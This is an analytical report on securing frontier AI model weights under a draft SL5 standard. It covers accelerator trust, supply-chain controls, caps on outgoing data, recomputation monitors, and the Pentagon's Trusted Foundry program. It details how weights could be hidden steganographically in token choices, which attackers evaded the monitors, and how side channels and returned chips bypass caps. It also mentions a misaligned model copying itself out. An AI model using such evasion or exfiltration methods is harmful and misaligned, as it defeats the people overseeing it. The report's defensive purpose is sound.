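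### Distrusting the host by trusting the accelerator

None of the features in the table protects the weights from a hostile accelerator, because the accelerator itself provides them all.

The draft reduces the number of chips that a lab has to trust. In the H100 setup that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, the weights are readable in both the host CPU and the GPU, so an attacker who controls either chip could take them. Under the draft, only the accelerator would hold them in readable form. This is a better design against most attackers, because the host runs far more software than the accelerator and is usually easier to hack.

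The drawback is that more now depends on the accelerator. It holds the keys, controls who may read its memory and which programs may run, and attests to its own state. On current systems, the CPU does some of this work. A state that could tamper with only one type of chip would have an even stronger reason to choose the accelerator.

Encryption would also make a hostile accelerator harder to watch. The draft calls for labs to check the enclave's traffic for hidden data and unusual patterns, but if accelerators encrypt everything they send, a monitor between them can observe only how much they send and when. The lab could add a gateway inside the enclave that decrypts answers and examines them before they reach the boundary, though the draft doesn't describe one. Encryption wouldn't interfere with the bandwidth cap, because hardware can limit the flow of data without reading it.

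The rule on firmware raises a similar difficulty. Accelerators must reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if it comes from someone with full control of the host. This keeps intruders out, but if a spy inside the manufacturer could get a malicious update signed, every chip would accept it. The SL5 Standard notes that whoever can modify the firmware can switch off memory isolation, attestation and the encrypted data paths.

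### The supply-chain controls

The draft mostly doesn't require strong evidence that the accelerator is trustworthy, which makes all this reliance on it harder to justify. The draft is an overlay on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. It reprints NIST's wording for each control and adds guidance for SL5. Six of the controls bear directly on whether hardware is trustworthy, and for four of them the added guidance begins with an instruction to apply another NIST publication, SP 800-161. That publication is a guide to supply-chain risk for all kinds of organizations and wasn't written with AI accelerators in mind.

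The first of the four is SR-3(1), on supplier diversity. A lab should avoid depending on any single source for critical components "where feasible", and use compensating measures where the market doesn't offer enough choice. Few companies make accelerators suitable for frontier training, so a lab could reasonably claim the exception for accelerators, even though they are the most important component it buys.

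SR-5(2), on tests before acceptance, is more specific. The lab tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host can't read isolated memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests could catch a defective product or a vendor's exaggerated claims, but they would not catch a dormant trojan, because a chip with one passes all three tests until something triggers it.

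Testing more chips wouldn't help. If a fraction f of the chips carry a trojan, and a test exposes it with probability d, then the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n chips is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

Suppose that an attacker has altered one chip in a hundred and that the test always detects an altered chip (d = 1). A sample of 100 chips would then have a 63 percent chance of revealing the tampering, and a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance. The draft doesn't specify a sample size, but if a trojan does nothing during the test, d is zero and so is P, however many chips are sampled.

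Some alterations escape detection even while they are active. An attacker could replace a chip's random number generator with a standard cipher that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a secret key. The output would pass every statistical test for randomness, but anyone who knew the secret key could predict every encryption key the chip creates and read the traffic those keys protect.

SR-9(1), the control that deals most directly with the factory, requires chip providers to use anti-tamper technology during design, manufacturing and integration. According to the draft, an attacker who can modify the chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms". This is correct for the accelerator's own defenses, including everything in the table above, but it is too strong if it also covers the air gap and the bandwidth cap, which don't depend on the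 accelerator. The draft doesn't specify which anti-tamper technologies it means or how a buyer would verify their use. A lab can put the requirement in a contract, but it then has to trust the chip maker, which may in turn have to trust its foundry.

Under SR-10, labs inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These methods are good at finding an extra component on a circuit board, a substituted chip or signs that somebody has opened a package. They are unlikely to find a small change to the circuit of a modern processor, whose transistors are too small for most laboratories to reverse-engineer. The draft doesn't specify how often to repeat the inspections or which components count as critical.

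Under SR-11, which covers counterfeits, labs are to buy from lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers. The SL5 Standard adds that the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry program could be useful for some components, although private companies can use it only as government contractors. Like attestation, an authenticity check doesn't help if somebody has compromised the manufacturer.

The last control, SA-20, has an organization build a critical component itself because it can't accept the risk of buying it. This could be the strongest of the six, but NIST leaves a blank for the names of the components, and the draft doesn't fill it in. The only specific advice is to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that the lab can maintain what it has built, which seems better suited to software than to chips. Under SA-20, a lab could design its own accelerator or the small device that enforces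 the bandwidth cap. The device would be much easier to design, and it may also be the better use of effort because containment depends on it.

Other controls extend the same approach to people and subcontractors. Chip makers would have to pass the lab's security terms on to their own suppliers, and the lab would assign sensitivity levels to outside engineers who work on critical components. This would help against a corrupt chip designer if the chip maker agreed, but a maker with more orders than it can fill may not let one customer vet its engineers.

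### Two suppliers for encryptors, but not for accelerators

The draft is much stricter about the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. SC-29 requires every connection between facilities to pass through at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, following an NSA principle known as the "Rule of Two". Each device must also be validated to at least Level 3 of the US standard for cryptographic modules. One of the draft's main open questions is whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker even with these protections.

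The rule limits what one dishonest supplier can achieve. If the outer encryptor is compromised, it receives only data that the inner one has already encrypted. If the inner one is compromised, it can read the data, but the outer one encrypts everything it sends. It could still try to leak data through the timing or size of its messages, but that is much slower. The protection also depends on the two devices being different inside. The draft requires only that different companies produce the encryptors, so two brands built around the same compromised chip would meet the requirement.

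The standard has no such rule for accelerators, and buying them from two makers would make theft of the weights more likely. Suppose that each supplier has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the other. With two encryptors in a row, the attacker needs both to be compromised, and the chance of that is 1 percent. With two kinds of accelerator side by side, each holding the full weights, the attacker needs only one, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single supplier.

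A lab could split the model so that each maker's chips held only half the weights, which would limit what one trojan could steal. To detect sabotage, the lab could also repeat part of a computation on the other maker's chips and compare the results. A trojan that corrupted one set of results would cause a mismatch, though small rounding differences between chips would complicate the comparison. The draft doesn't discuss either possibility.

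### The case for this order of priorities

The main stated reason for relying on other defenses is lack of time. Thiergart argued in her talk that "we don't have time to onshore the supply chain", meaning to bring it to the United States. She thought that human-level AI might be less than two years away and that labs needed SL5 infrastructure within one to two years. Labs would therefore have to use "compensating controls" for weaknesses they couldn't remove. She applied the same reasoning to staff, arguing that labs employ many foreign engineers whom they can't replace and that government clearances take too long.

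She also argued that every complication in a system gives an attacker another way in, so labs should make their systems radically simpler. That argument supports containment, because a lab can minimize the software in an enclave and build a simple device to limit outgoing data, but it can't simplify an accelerator that another company designs.

Containment also works against several kinds of attacker at once. A bandwidth cap hinders a hostile chip, a hacker and a bribed employee. It would also hinder a misaligned AI model that tried to copy itself out, whereas a vetted foundry would do nothing about such a model. Thiergart wants labs to treat their models as a new kind of insider threat. She doesn't believe anyone could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she thinks strong containment would give people time to find better solutions.

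The draft's guidance on supply chains is thin partly because of its format. Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay to highlight what SL5 adds to existing rules, so they may consider a control important even where they only cite NIST. But NIST's general guidance has to serve organizations with much weaker adversaries, and the draft adds little to it that would help labs against an attacker who could get into a chip factory.

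The argument from time is persuasive for theft, because containment can compensate for an untrustworthy chip. It is weaker for sabotage, which Thiergart considers a growing danger. In her view, once AI does most AI research, a lab that loses even days or weeks to sabotage might never catch up with its rival. She worries in particular about sabotage that is hard to detect and has gradual effects. A trojan that occasionally corrupts a calculation would cause this kind of damage without getting past any barrier. The best defenses would be honest chips or independent checks of their results, and the draft has little on either.

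### Whether suitable accelerators will exist in time

The accelerator requirements have their own timing problem. Designers have to build security features into a chip before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. The SL5 Standard stresses that these features take years to develop and that a lab can't influence a product afterward, so it urges labs to approach chip makers while new accelerators are still in the architecture phase. The draft was published only two to three years before the target date of 2028 or 2029.

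The SL5 Standard lists two open questions: whether suitable accelerators will be available, and whether the defenses against composition attacks will be practical for training, inference and research on a model's inner workings. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

If the chips come late, a lab could still build most of the containment around today's accelerators, because the air gap, the bandwidth cap and the shielded racks don't require new accelerator features. The lab would have less protection against a compromised host, but that host would sit inside the same enclave, behind the same cap. A lab that waited for better accelerators and neglected containment would be worse off, because even a chip with every feature on the list could leave the factory with a trojan in it.

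## Whether a cap on outgoing data holds against a hostile accelerator

A cap on outgoing data works the same way even if the accelerator is hostile, because separate hardware enforces it. The defender doesn't need to know how an attacker might hide the data. They can assume that every outgoing byte is stolen and calculate how long a usable copy of the weights would take to leave. That time depends on how small a usable copy can be and how much data the system must send out to do its job.

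### How long a copy takes to leave

Suppose a model takes up one terabyte (1,000 GB) and stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. It then has 500 billion weights. A thief can round each weight to four bits and still have a good model, so a usable copy is 250 GB. The time needed to send it out is

t = (N × b) / (8 × C)

where N is the number of weights, b the bits kept per weight and C the cap in bytes per year or month.

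RAND's 2024 limit for SL4 is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, which is 50 GB a year for this model. At that rate, the copy would take five years to leave. RAND's limit for SL5 is 50 GB a month, and at that rate the same copy would take five months.

SL5 seems weaker than SL4 because its cap covers all data leaving the isolated network, while the SL4 cap covers only continuous traffic. The SL4 cap still applies to any network link out of an SL5 site. The rest of the data would leave on reviewed discs, which in this example could hold at most 10 GB each. A thief who relied on discs would need approval for 25 full ones, at five a month, which would stand out where such transfers are rare.

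At SL5, human review and the controls inherited from SL4 provide more of the protection than the cap on outgoing data does. Review is a doubtful defense against a hostile accelerator, because reviewers cannot see data hidden in the last digits of a long table of results.

The SL5 cap is a fixed amount of data, so exfiltrating a ten-terabyte model would take 50 months. Under the SL4 cap, which is a percentage of the model's size, it would take five years for a model of any size.

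A limit on each user's outgoing data does not replace a limit on the total. At SL3, RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with 50 accounts as an example. Together, those accounts could send out 50 GB a month, or the full 250 GB copy in five months.

### Smaller copies

RAND more cautiously assumes the copy is a tenth of the full size, or 100 GB. Sending it out would take two years under the SL4 limit and two months under the SL5 limit.

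Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested whether a thief could compress a model more than companies usually do. Companies need compressed models to run quickly, but a thief only needs a copy that can be repaired later. The method replaces each small group of weights with the closest entry in a short codebook. After the theft, the thief trains the damaged model to restore its abilities.

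The results vary a lot between models. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, compression to 1.15 bits per weight lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent after repair training. On a model with 7 billion weights, compression to about 1.5 bits per weight lowered the score from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, though with only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues also compressed a 70-billion-weight model to 0.1 bits per weight, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. Their headline claim of 16-fold to 100-fold compression is therefore well supported only near the lower end, and only for a small model.

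| Copy of the one-terabyte model | Size | Time at 50 GB a year | Time at 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 16 bits per weight | 1,000 GB | 20 years | 20 months |
| 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | 5 years | 5 months |
| RAND's assumption of a tenth | 100 GB | 2 years | 2 months |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 72 GB | 17 months | 6 weeks |
| 0.1 bits per weight, if such a copy works | 6 GB | 6 weeks | 4 days |

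Building a codebook for 500 billion weights is much harder than rounding them to four bits, and a trojan made of a few hundred transistors could not do it alone. The trojan would have to let in malicious firmware or software to do the work, and Brown and colleagues note that a defender might notice the extra computation.

They also tried to make theft harder by changing the weights. Special training made a model only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another defense regularly scrambles the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo this with little compute for a single layer, though rebuilding a whole model seemed much harder. Lowering the cap is more reliable. A cap of about 14 GB a year would make a 72 GB copy take five years to steal.

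How slow a leak must be depends on how quickly the model becomes outdated. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a leak lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer valuable. By that standard, a leak that takes five years is probably slow enough, but one that takes six weeks is not.

### Room for research, but not for the public

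Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, slower than a modem from the early 1990s. At four bytes per token (a word fragment that a language model reads or writes), it allows about 400 tokens of plain text a second, enough to keep about 70 people reading continuously.

Training can work within this limit because it takes in enormous amounts of data, which the cap doesn't restrict, but has to send out little more than progress figures, test scores and error messages. Internal research is harder to fit because eight AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, would reach the cap if all their text crossed the boundary. A lab would have to keep most of that text inside and send out only conclusions or short instructions, as the SL5 Standard proposes.

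A large public service can't operate this way. For a service like GPT-4, Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits. That is three terabytes a day, which would use up a year's allowance in 24 minutes. The cap would allow only about 4,600 such users.

Image and speech output make the problem worse. In the same estimates, a user who also gets one image and half an hour of speech a day receives about a thousand times as much data as one who gets only text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce speech and images, so that only text has to leave the protected machines.

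### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A public provider can still limit outgoing data to what its customers need. The thief then has to hide the weights in the model's answers, which is called steganography. At each step, a language model calculates how likely each possible next token is, and the software picks one partly at random. A compromised server could encode data in these picks. The text would look normal to customers, but an accomplice with an account could decode the data.

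Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this would take as

T = (M × c) / (E × A × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits each user receives per day, A the number of accounts the thief controls and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights, up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to a tenth.

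At the highest of these values, if users receive only text, stealing the model would take 6,000 days uncompressed and about 190 days after 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days and less than four days. A faster theft is also less likely to be detected. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day, which would give the 6,000-day theft a 0.25 percent chance of success and the 190-day theft an 83 percent chance. That detection rate is a guess, and they expect it to vary greatly with the situation.

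### Recomputing the answers

A provider can make hidden messages much harder to send by checking the model's random choices of tokens. If the provider records the seed, the starting number for those choices, a second server with the same model can work out which token the first should have picked.

The two servers' outputs don't match perfectly, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round the result differently. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the server outputs. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three alternatives. A thief who wants to go unnoticed has to hide data in these near-ties.

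In a defense built by Rinberg and colleagues, the provider logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated server recomputes a random sample, and the security team investigates suspicious differences. To bound how much a thief could send undetected, the researchers counted how many tokens the server would accept at each position. If it would accept k tokens at a position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits.

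They tested this on open models with up to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, the check left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity, which would make a theft more than 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days, up from a minimum of about one. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1 in 100 in the abstract and as 1 in 10,000 later.

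Checking an answer takes much less server time than generating it, because the second server can process the finished answer all at once. The second server can also check only a random sample. If 1 percent of messages carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. A trojan can escape an acceptance test by staying dormant, but it has to alter the output to leak weights this way, and the second server can look for that change.

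A monitor can sample a bad message and still fail to recognize it, because a patient thief may change only a few tokens per answer. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) therefore combined evidence across answers in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Their monitor keeps a running score that rises when mismatches are more frequent, or harder to explain by rounding, than in normal traffic. They set the threshold so that the chance of any false alarm stays below 1 percent, however long the monitor runs.

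They tested two kinds of attacker on four models, each over 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers:

- An attacker who didn't know the seed couldn't tell which token the checker expected. The monitor caught this attacker in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, with no false alarms.
- An attacker who knew the seed could alter tokens only where there was a near-tie. At the highest leak rates tested, the monitor caught this attacker in every stream on two models, in fewer than 2 percent of streams on a third, and never on the fourth.

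The monitor did badly on two of the four models, both of which are mixtures of experts, as many large models are. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to conclude that this architecture caused the poor results.

They also tested the rule from Rinberg and colleagues, which is applied to one token at a time. It raised alarms on nearly all honest streams and never caught the attacker who didn't know the seed. The comparison is a little harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine the evidence, and the later team chose to raise the alarm at the first token rated dangerous.

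The undetected leaks carried only about 0.03 bits per token on the fourth model. If a provider also applied the 50 GB annual cap, and leaks at this rate were never detected, the 250 GB copy would take about 5,000 years to leak out, while a 32-byte encryption key would take about 20 seconds. Recomputation and a cap together can therefore make it impractical to steal the weights through text, but they can't protect a short secret.

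### Whether the checker needs different chips

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the checking server is honest. They suggest protecting it with a trusted execution environment, simple code or an older version of the software, or by having separate teams run several checkers. Most of these measures are aimed at hackers and corrupt employees. They don't help if the checker's accelerators come from the same compromised factory as the ones that produced the answers. The checker receives the answer it is checking, so a trojan that recognized the task could report a match.

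The checker therefore needs chips from an independent source if the accelerator is hostile. It needs relatively few, and they can be slow. Rinberg and colleagues mention that even ordinary CPUs could do the work. The checker also holds a copy of the weights, but it only has to send out a verdict on each answer, so its own cap on outgoing data can be extremely low.

Independent chips make the comparison less precise. On identical hardware, software can add numbers in a fixed order and get exactly the same result each time, so any mismatch is suspicious. Different chips round differently, so the defender has to tolerate more mismatches, which makes theft easier to hide. Karvonen and colleagues checked answers across NVIDIA's A100 and H200 GPUs. They could still detect large deviations, but on one of their two models a small change in the sampling settings became harder to distinguish from normal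 variation. Because NVIDIA makes both GPUs, the experiment doesn't show how well another company's chip would work as a checker.

Another difficulty is that the monitor built by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues learned what was normal from 250 answers known to be honest. If an accelerator was hostile when it arrived, the lab may have no honest answers from it. A trojan that altered tokens while the monitor was learning would raise the number of mismatches the monitor later accepts.

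Taking the final choice of token away from the accelerator would help. A small separate chip could hold the seed and pick each token from the probabilities the accelerator supplies. A hostile accelerator would then be in the same position as the attacker who doesn't know the seed, whom the monitor caught quickly. Rinberg and colleagues describe a partial version, in which a trusted system releases the random numbers one token at a time so that the server can't plan ahead.

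### Ways around the cap

A cap limits only the data that passes through it. An accelerator could also send signals by radio or through the timing of its answers. The SL5 Standard calls for shielded racks to block radio signals. If the accelerator could delay each answer by one of 1,024 distinguishable amounts, it would send ten extra bits per answer without adding to the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues exclude such channels from their analysis and recommend sending answers at a steady pace.

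Such slow routes matter mainly for stealing keys. The cap doesn't stop a key from getting out either, since a 32-byte key takes a fiftieth of a second to send at 1.6 kilobytes a second. To use the key, the thief would still need an encrypted copy of the weights, for example from a backup.

The SL5 Standard allows encrypted media for large transfers, and these could supply that copy if they carried the complete weights to another site. If a hostile accelerator had leaked the key, an accomplice would need only a few minutes or hours alone with the disk. The lab could guard against this by encrypting each disk a second time, on a device from another supplier, with a key that no accelerator holds.

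Model weights could also leave inside failed accelerators. Accelerators in large clusters regularly fail, and a buyer would normally return a faulty one to the manufacturer for repair or replacement. If the manufacturer is the attacker, or employs a spy, the lab would be handing the chip to the thief. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, but a malicious designer could add permanent storage. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so one returned accelerator could in principle carry more data than the SL4 cap would let out in five years. A trojan could also fake a fault to get the chip sent back.

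This attack would not be easy, because each accelerator in a large cluster normally handles only part of the model. The thief might need several returns or a way to gather the parts on one chip. An X-ray could reveal an extra memory chip inside the package, but a key would fit in the small permanent memory that accelerators already have for firmware and settings, so an X-ray would show nothing unusual.

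There seems to be no public research on data leaving a facility inside failed accelerators. The supply-chain controls that Thiergart and colleagues selected from NIST's catalog don't include the one on disposing of components, though a later version of their selection may add it. RAND allows no storage devices except the special security modules to leave an isolated network. Read strictly, that rule would also keep failed accelerators inside. The safest policy is to destroy them on site and give up any replacement that depends on returning them.

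A cap on outgoing data does not protect against sabotage, even if it cannot be bypassed. The independent checker could catch some wrong answers from a finished model, but errors introduced during training would need separate checks.

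## The Pentagon's trusted chip foundries

A cap on outgoing data works even if the accelerator is compromised, but the chip that enforces the cap has to be trustworthy. The US Defense Department has run a program for buying trustworthy chips since 2004, the longest public trial of supply-chain assurance for hardware.

### One company's factories

In 2003, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The Defense Department and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry program the following year, and IBM received a ten-year contract, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

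In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) described the program's results to Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. IBM was the only US-based company that could make the advanced chips the government wanted. From 2006, the program also accredited makers of older kinds of chip, and by August 2014 it had 64 suppliers, 16 of which could fabricate chips. Customers made little use of the 63 suppliers other than IBM, mainly because those suppliers couldn't match IBM's technology.

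In October 2014, IBM announced that it would leave chip manufacturing and pay GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners, $1.5 billion to take over the business. The sale closed in July 2015, after a government review that put the plants under a special security agreement. The Pentagon's strategy had covered tampering and the theft of designs, but not the possibility that its only advanced supplier would quit. Mak reported that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative.

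The arrangement continued after the sale. GlobalFoundries later won a ten-year, $3.1 billion contract, the third consecutive contract of its kind, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. The number of accredited suppliers had grown to 83 by September 2023, but Chesebrough (2023) counted only 16 foundries among them.

The trusted foundries' technology still fell behind. Chip makers label each manufacturing generation with a length in nanometers (nm), and smaller numbers are newer. Merritt's *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (2017) reported that the former IBM plant was limited to 32 nm and older processes. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) puts the limit at 90 nm for about the same period, which is hard to reconcile with Merritt's figure and with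 IBM's role as the advanced supplier. The Defense Department accredited GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process in March 2023. NVIDIA had introduced an accelerator built on another company's 12 nm process almost six years earlier, and by then it was selling the H100, built on a 5 nm-class process.

### What accreditation covers

The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon office, accredits suppliers. It assesses the people and processes involved in designing, making and distributing a chip. Suppliers need security clearances for their staff and premises. In the strictest arrangement, engineers design the chip on a classified network, cleared staff oversee the handling of wafers and masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), and packaging takes place in a protected room.

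These rules help keep a design secret but provide little evidence about the finished chip. Congress asked the Air Force's chief scientist to assemble 27 experts from government, industry and universities, and Coleman (2023) presented their consensus in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*. They found that the program relies on the assumption that commercial practice keeps chips free of tampering, but doesn't verify it. They wrote that it is "reasonable to assume (but impossible to prove)" that cleared staff haven't subverted production. A chip could therefore leave an accredited plant with a trojan that a cleared engineer had added, or that was already in the design when the plant received it.

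The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies describes the program more favorably, saying that it covers design, packaging and testing as well as fabrication, and that it provides integrity as well as secrecy. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the program does aim at integrity but pursues it mostly by trusting vetted people.

The requirement to use accredited suppliers is also narrow. It applies only to chips made specially for the military, whereas most of the electronics in military systems are off-the-shelf parts. NVIDIA GPUs are off-the-shelf parts, so even the strictest version of the rule would not have covered the most important component in an AI cluster.

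### Judging a chip by evidence

The department found it needed another method when a new military GPS receiver required a chip that no accredited plant could make, and senior officials refused to waive the rule. The project team spent more than two years finding a way to use a commercial factory. Part of the solution was to leave the military features out of the design and load them after manufacture, so the factory never held anything secret. The team proposed other safeguards for the commercial process, which became the model for a broader policy.

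The department began moving to this approach, which it called "quantifiable assurance", in July 2020. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the department had missed a legal deadline of January 2021 for the necessary standards. The NSA had declined to help lead the work because it couldn't expand its threat analysis quickly enough. The department had said it couldn't plan the transition until somebody proved that the new method was at least as protective as the old one. A congressional committee worried that this standard of proof, which the old model had never met, was an "insurmountable hurdle" because any security model is hard to prove.

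Coleman's panel objected to the name, because nobody can measure assurance as a number. The department now writes of evidence-based assurance, which works roughly as follows:

1. The buyer rates the chip. National Security Agency's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* describes three levels, which depend on how much damage the failure or subversion of the whole system would do to the country and how critical the chip is to that system.
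2. The buyer lists the ways an attacker could interfere at each stage, from the first requirements to delivery.
3. For each threat, the buyer chooses a countermeasure and the records that would show whether it worked. An unexplained delay in production, for example, might mean that somebody had an opportunity to tamper with a batch.
4. The designer and the foundry hand over these records, most of which they already keep for quality control.
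5. Independent reviewers look for anomalies. They might compare the chip's floor plan with the list of circuit blocks that engineers had checked, to see whether something is on the chip that shouldn't be there.
6. The buyer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The records don't produce a simple pass or fail.

The department tried this on three chips from the defense contractors BAE and Raytheon. Intel made two of them and GlobalFoundries made the third. Design began in November 2021 and fabrication finished in May 2023. Both foundries delivered the requested data, and the exercise uncovered inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. But the pilots covered only the lowest of the three levels and left out packaging. Reviewers had to compare much of the material by hand, and licensing restrictions limited who could see it. In the GPS project, suppliers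 withheld so many licensed circuit blocks that the government couldn't rebuild the design and verify it independently.

A hostile foundry is a more basic problem, because it would supply the records meant to expose it. Faking those records would be harder than passing an attestation check, since thousands of measurements would have to agree with each other and with the finished chips, but the reviewers would still depend heavily on the foundry's honesty. The method also needs the foundry's cooperation, and the largest foundries have little reason to reveal their most valuable trade secrets to a customer that buys few chips.

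Under the Department of Defense's current policy, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), military buyers are to get custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. They may also use evidence-based assurance, or another risk-based method approved by the head of the relevant service or agency. Use of an accredited supplier is now one of several kinds of evidence to consider, alongside test results, the chip's security features, checks against counterfeits and the handling of circuit blocks licensed from other companies.

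Detailed instructions have been slow to follow. In August 2026, the NSA published its first guidance on custom chips with fixed circuits, including a catalog of threats in 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The guidance covers only the lowest of three levels of assurance, and the NSA has not yet published the guides for the other two.

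### The stages most open to tampering

Coleman's panel disagreed with the program's original priorities. It judged a chip factory to be one of the hardest places to tamper with a chip, and the steps before and after it to be easier:

| Stage | Risk of tampering, as the panel rated it |
|---|---|
| Design | High |
| Verification of the design | Medium to high |
| Making the masks | Medium to low |
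| Fabricating the wafers | Medium to low |
| Packaging | High |
| Testing of finished chips | High |
| Configuration and programming | High |

The panel reasoned that a modern factory is highly automated and measures everything, so a spy would struggle to change a chip unnoticed. It therefore recommended against prioritizing further protection of mask making and wafer fabrication, which had received most of the attention. Several panel members worked for chip companies, so they knew the factories well but also had an interest in looser rules. The panel's argument is weaker if the factory's management cooperates with the spy, because management would control the measurements.

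The ratings are bad news for data-center AI accelerators, which go through unusually elaborate packaging that joins one or more large processor chips to stacks of memory. The pilots didn't test packaging. According to Rambus, which sells chip security technology, multi-chip modules and 3D packaging are outside the main scope of the NSA's new guidance. A manufacturer might install a chip's secret keys during configuration, and anyone who copied the keys at that stage could impersonate the chip in an attestation check.

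### Whether an accredited plant could make an accelerator

A leading accelerator needs processors made with one of the newest manufacturing techniques, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that deliver data very quickly), and advanced packaging to connect the two. No accredited site is publicly known to supply all three.

GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field* names accredited plants in Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. SkyWater, a smaller US manufacturer, has an accredited packaging site in Florida as well as its plant in Minnesota, according to Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology*. I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024) reports the accreditation of a New York factory that makes power chips.

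| Site | What it offers | What an accelerator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, New York and Vermont | Processes down to 12 nm | A newer process, fast memory, advanced packaging |
| SkyWater, Minnesota | Older processes | The same |
| SkyWater, Florida | Advanced packaging | Processors and memory, and proof that the site can package something this large |
| onsemi, New York | Power chips | Almost everything except parts of the power supply |
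| Intel's Secure Enclave program, Arizona and elsewhere | Leading-edge processes | Fast memory and an accelerator designed for Intel's process |

The table includes Intel's program, although no public announcement seems to confirm that Intel's newest process has the older accreditation. In 2023, Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit anything more advanced than 12 nm. Estimates of the cost of adding classified handling to a commercial plant ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel considered none of them credible.

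The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for NVIDIA's accelerators, and some of that work has moved to the United States. In October 2025, NVIDIA and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell processors from TSMC's plant in Arizona. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and most high-bandwidth memory came from Asia. The packaging company Amkor was building a plant in Arizona that it expected to open in 2028.

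Making chips in Arizona leaves their supply less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan and puts the factory under US law. It offers less protection against trojans, because the Arizona plant works from the same designs and would reproduce anything malicious in them. Being in the US also doesn't automatically make the plant an accredited trusted foundry.

Secure Enclave, which is unrelated to the SL5 Standard's Weight Enclaves, is a bigger change in principle. Intel describes it as a protected overlay within its commercial factories, which it is developing with the Department of the Air Force to produce sensitive chips entirely in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out the defense program that paid Nvidia and others* (2026) reports that the award was made in November 2024 and is worth up to $3 billion. Secure Enclave builds on a related program for advanced packaging and on RAMP-C,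 which Intel completed in July after nearly five years (Intel, 2026). RAMP-C produced prototypes and helped early customers try out 18A, then Intel's most advanced process.

Secure Enclave gives the government access to leading-edge production under special protection for the first time since it depended on IBM, but the program doesn't supply an accelerator design. NVIDIA and Intel have an agreement on custom processors, but it doesn't commit NVIDIA to having Intel manufacture NVIDIA's own chips. A design made for TSMC's process would need extensive rework before Intel could produce it. Outside customers accounted for only $293 million of Intel's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about 5 percent. To get a leading accelerator from Secure Enclave, the government would therefore have to persuade a company to design one for Intel's process, then obtain memory for it.

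### Failure or limited success

The Trusted Foundry program set out to provide the Pentagon with leading-edge chips but ended up many years behind. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, argue that the program cut the Pentagon off from modern manufacturing and limited the partners it could work with. As an example, they say the Pentagon would have had to start around 2018 to have its own AI supercomputer in time, but its security rules would have required chips made with a much older process.

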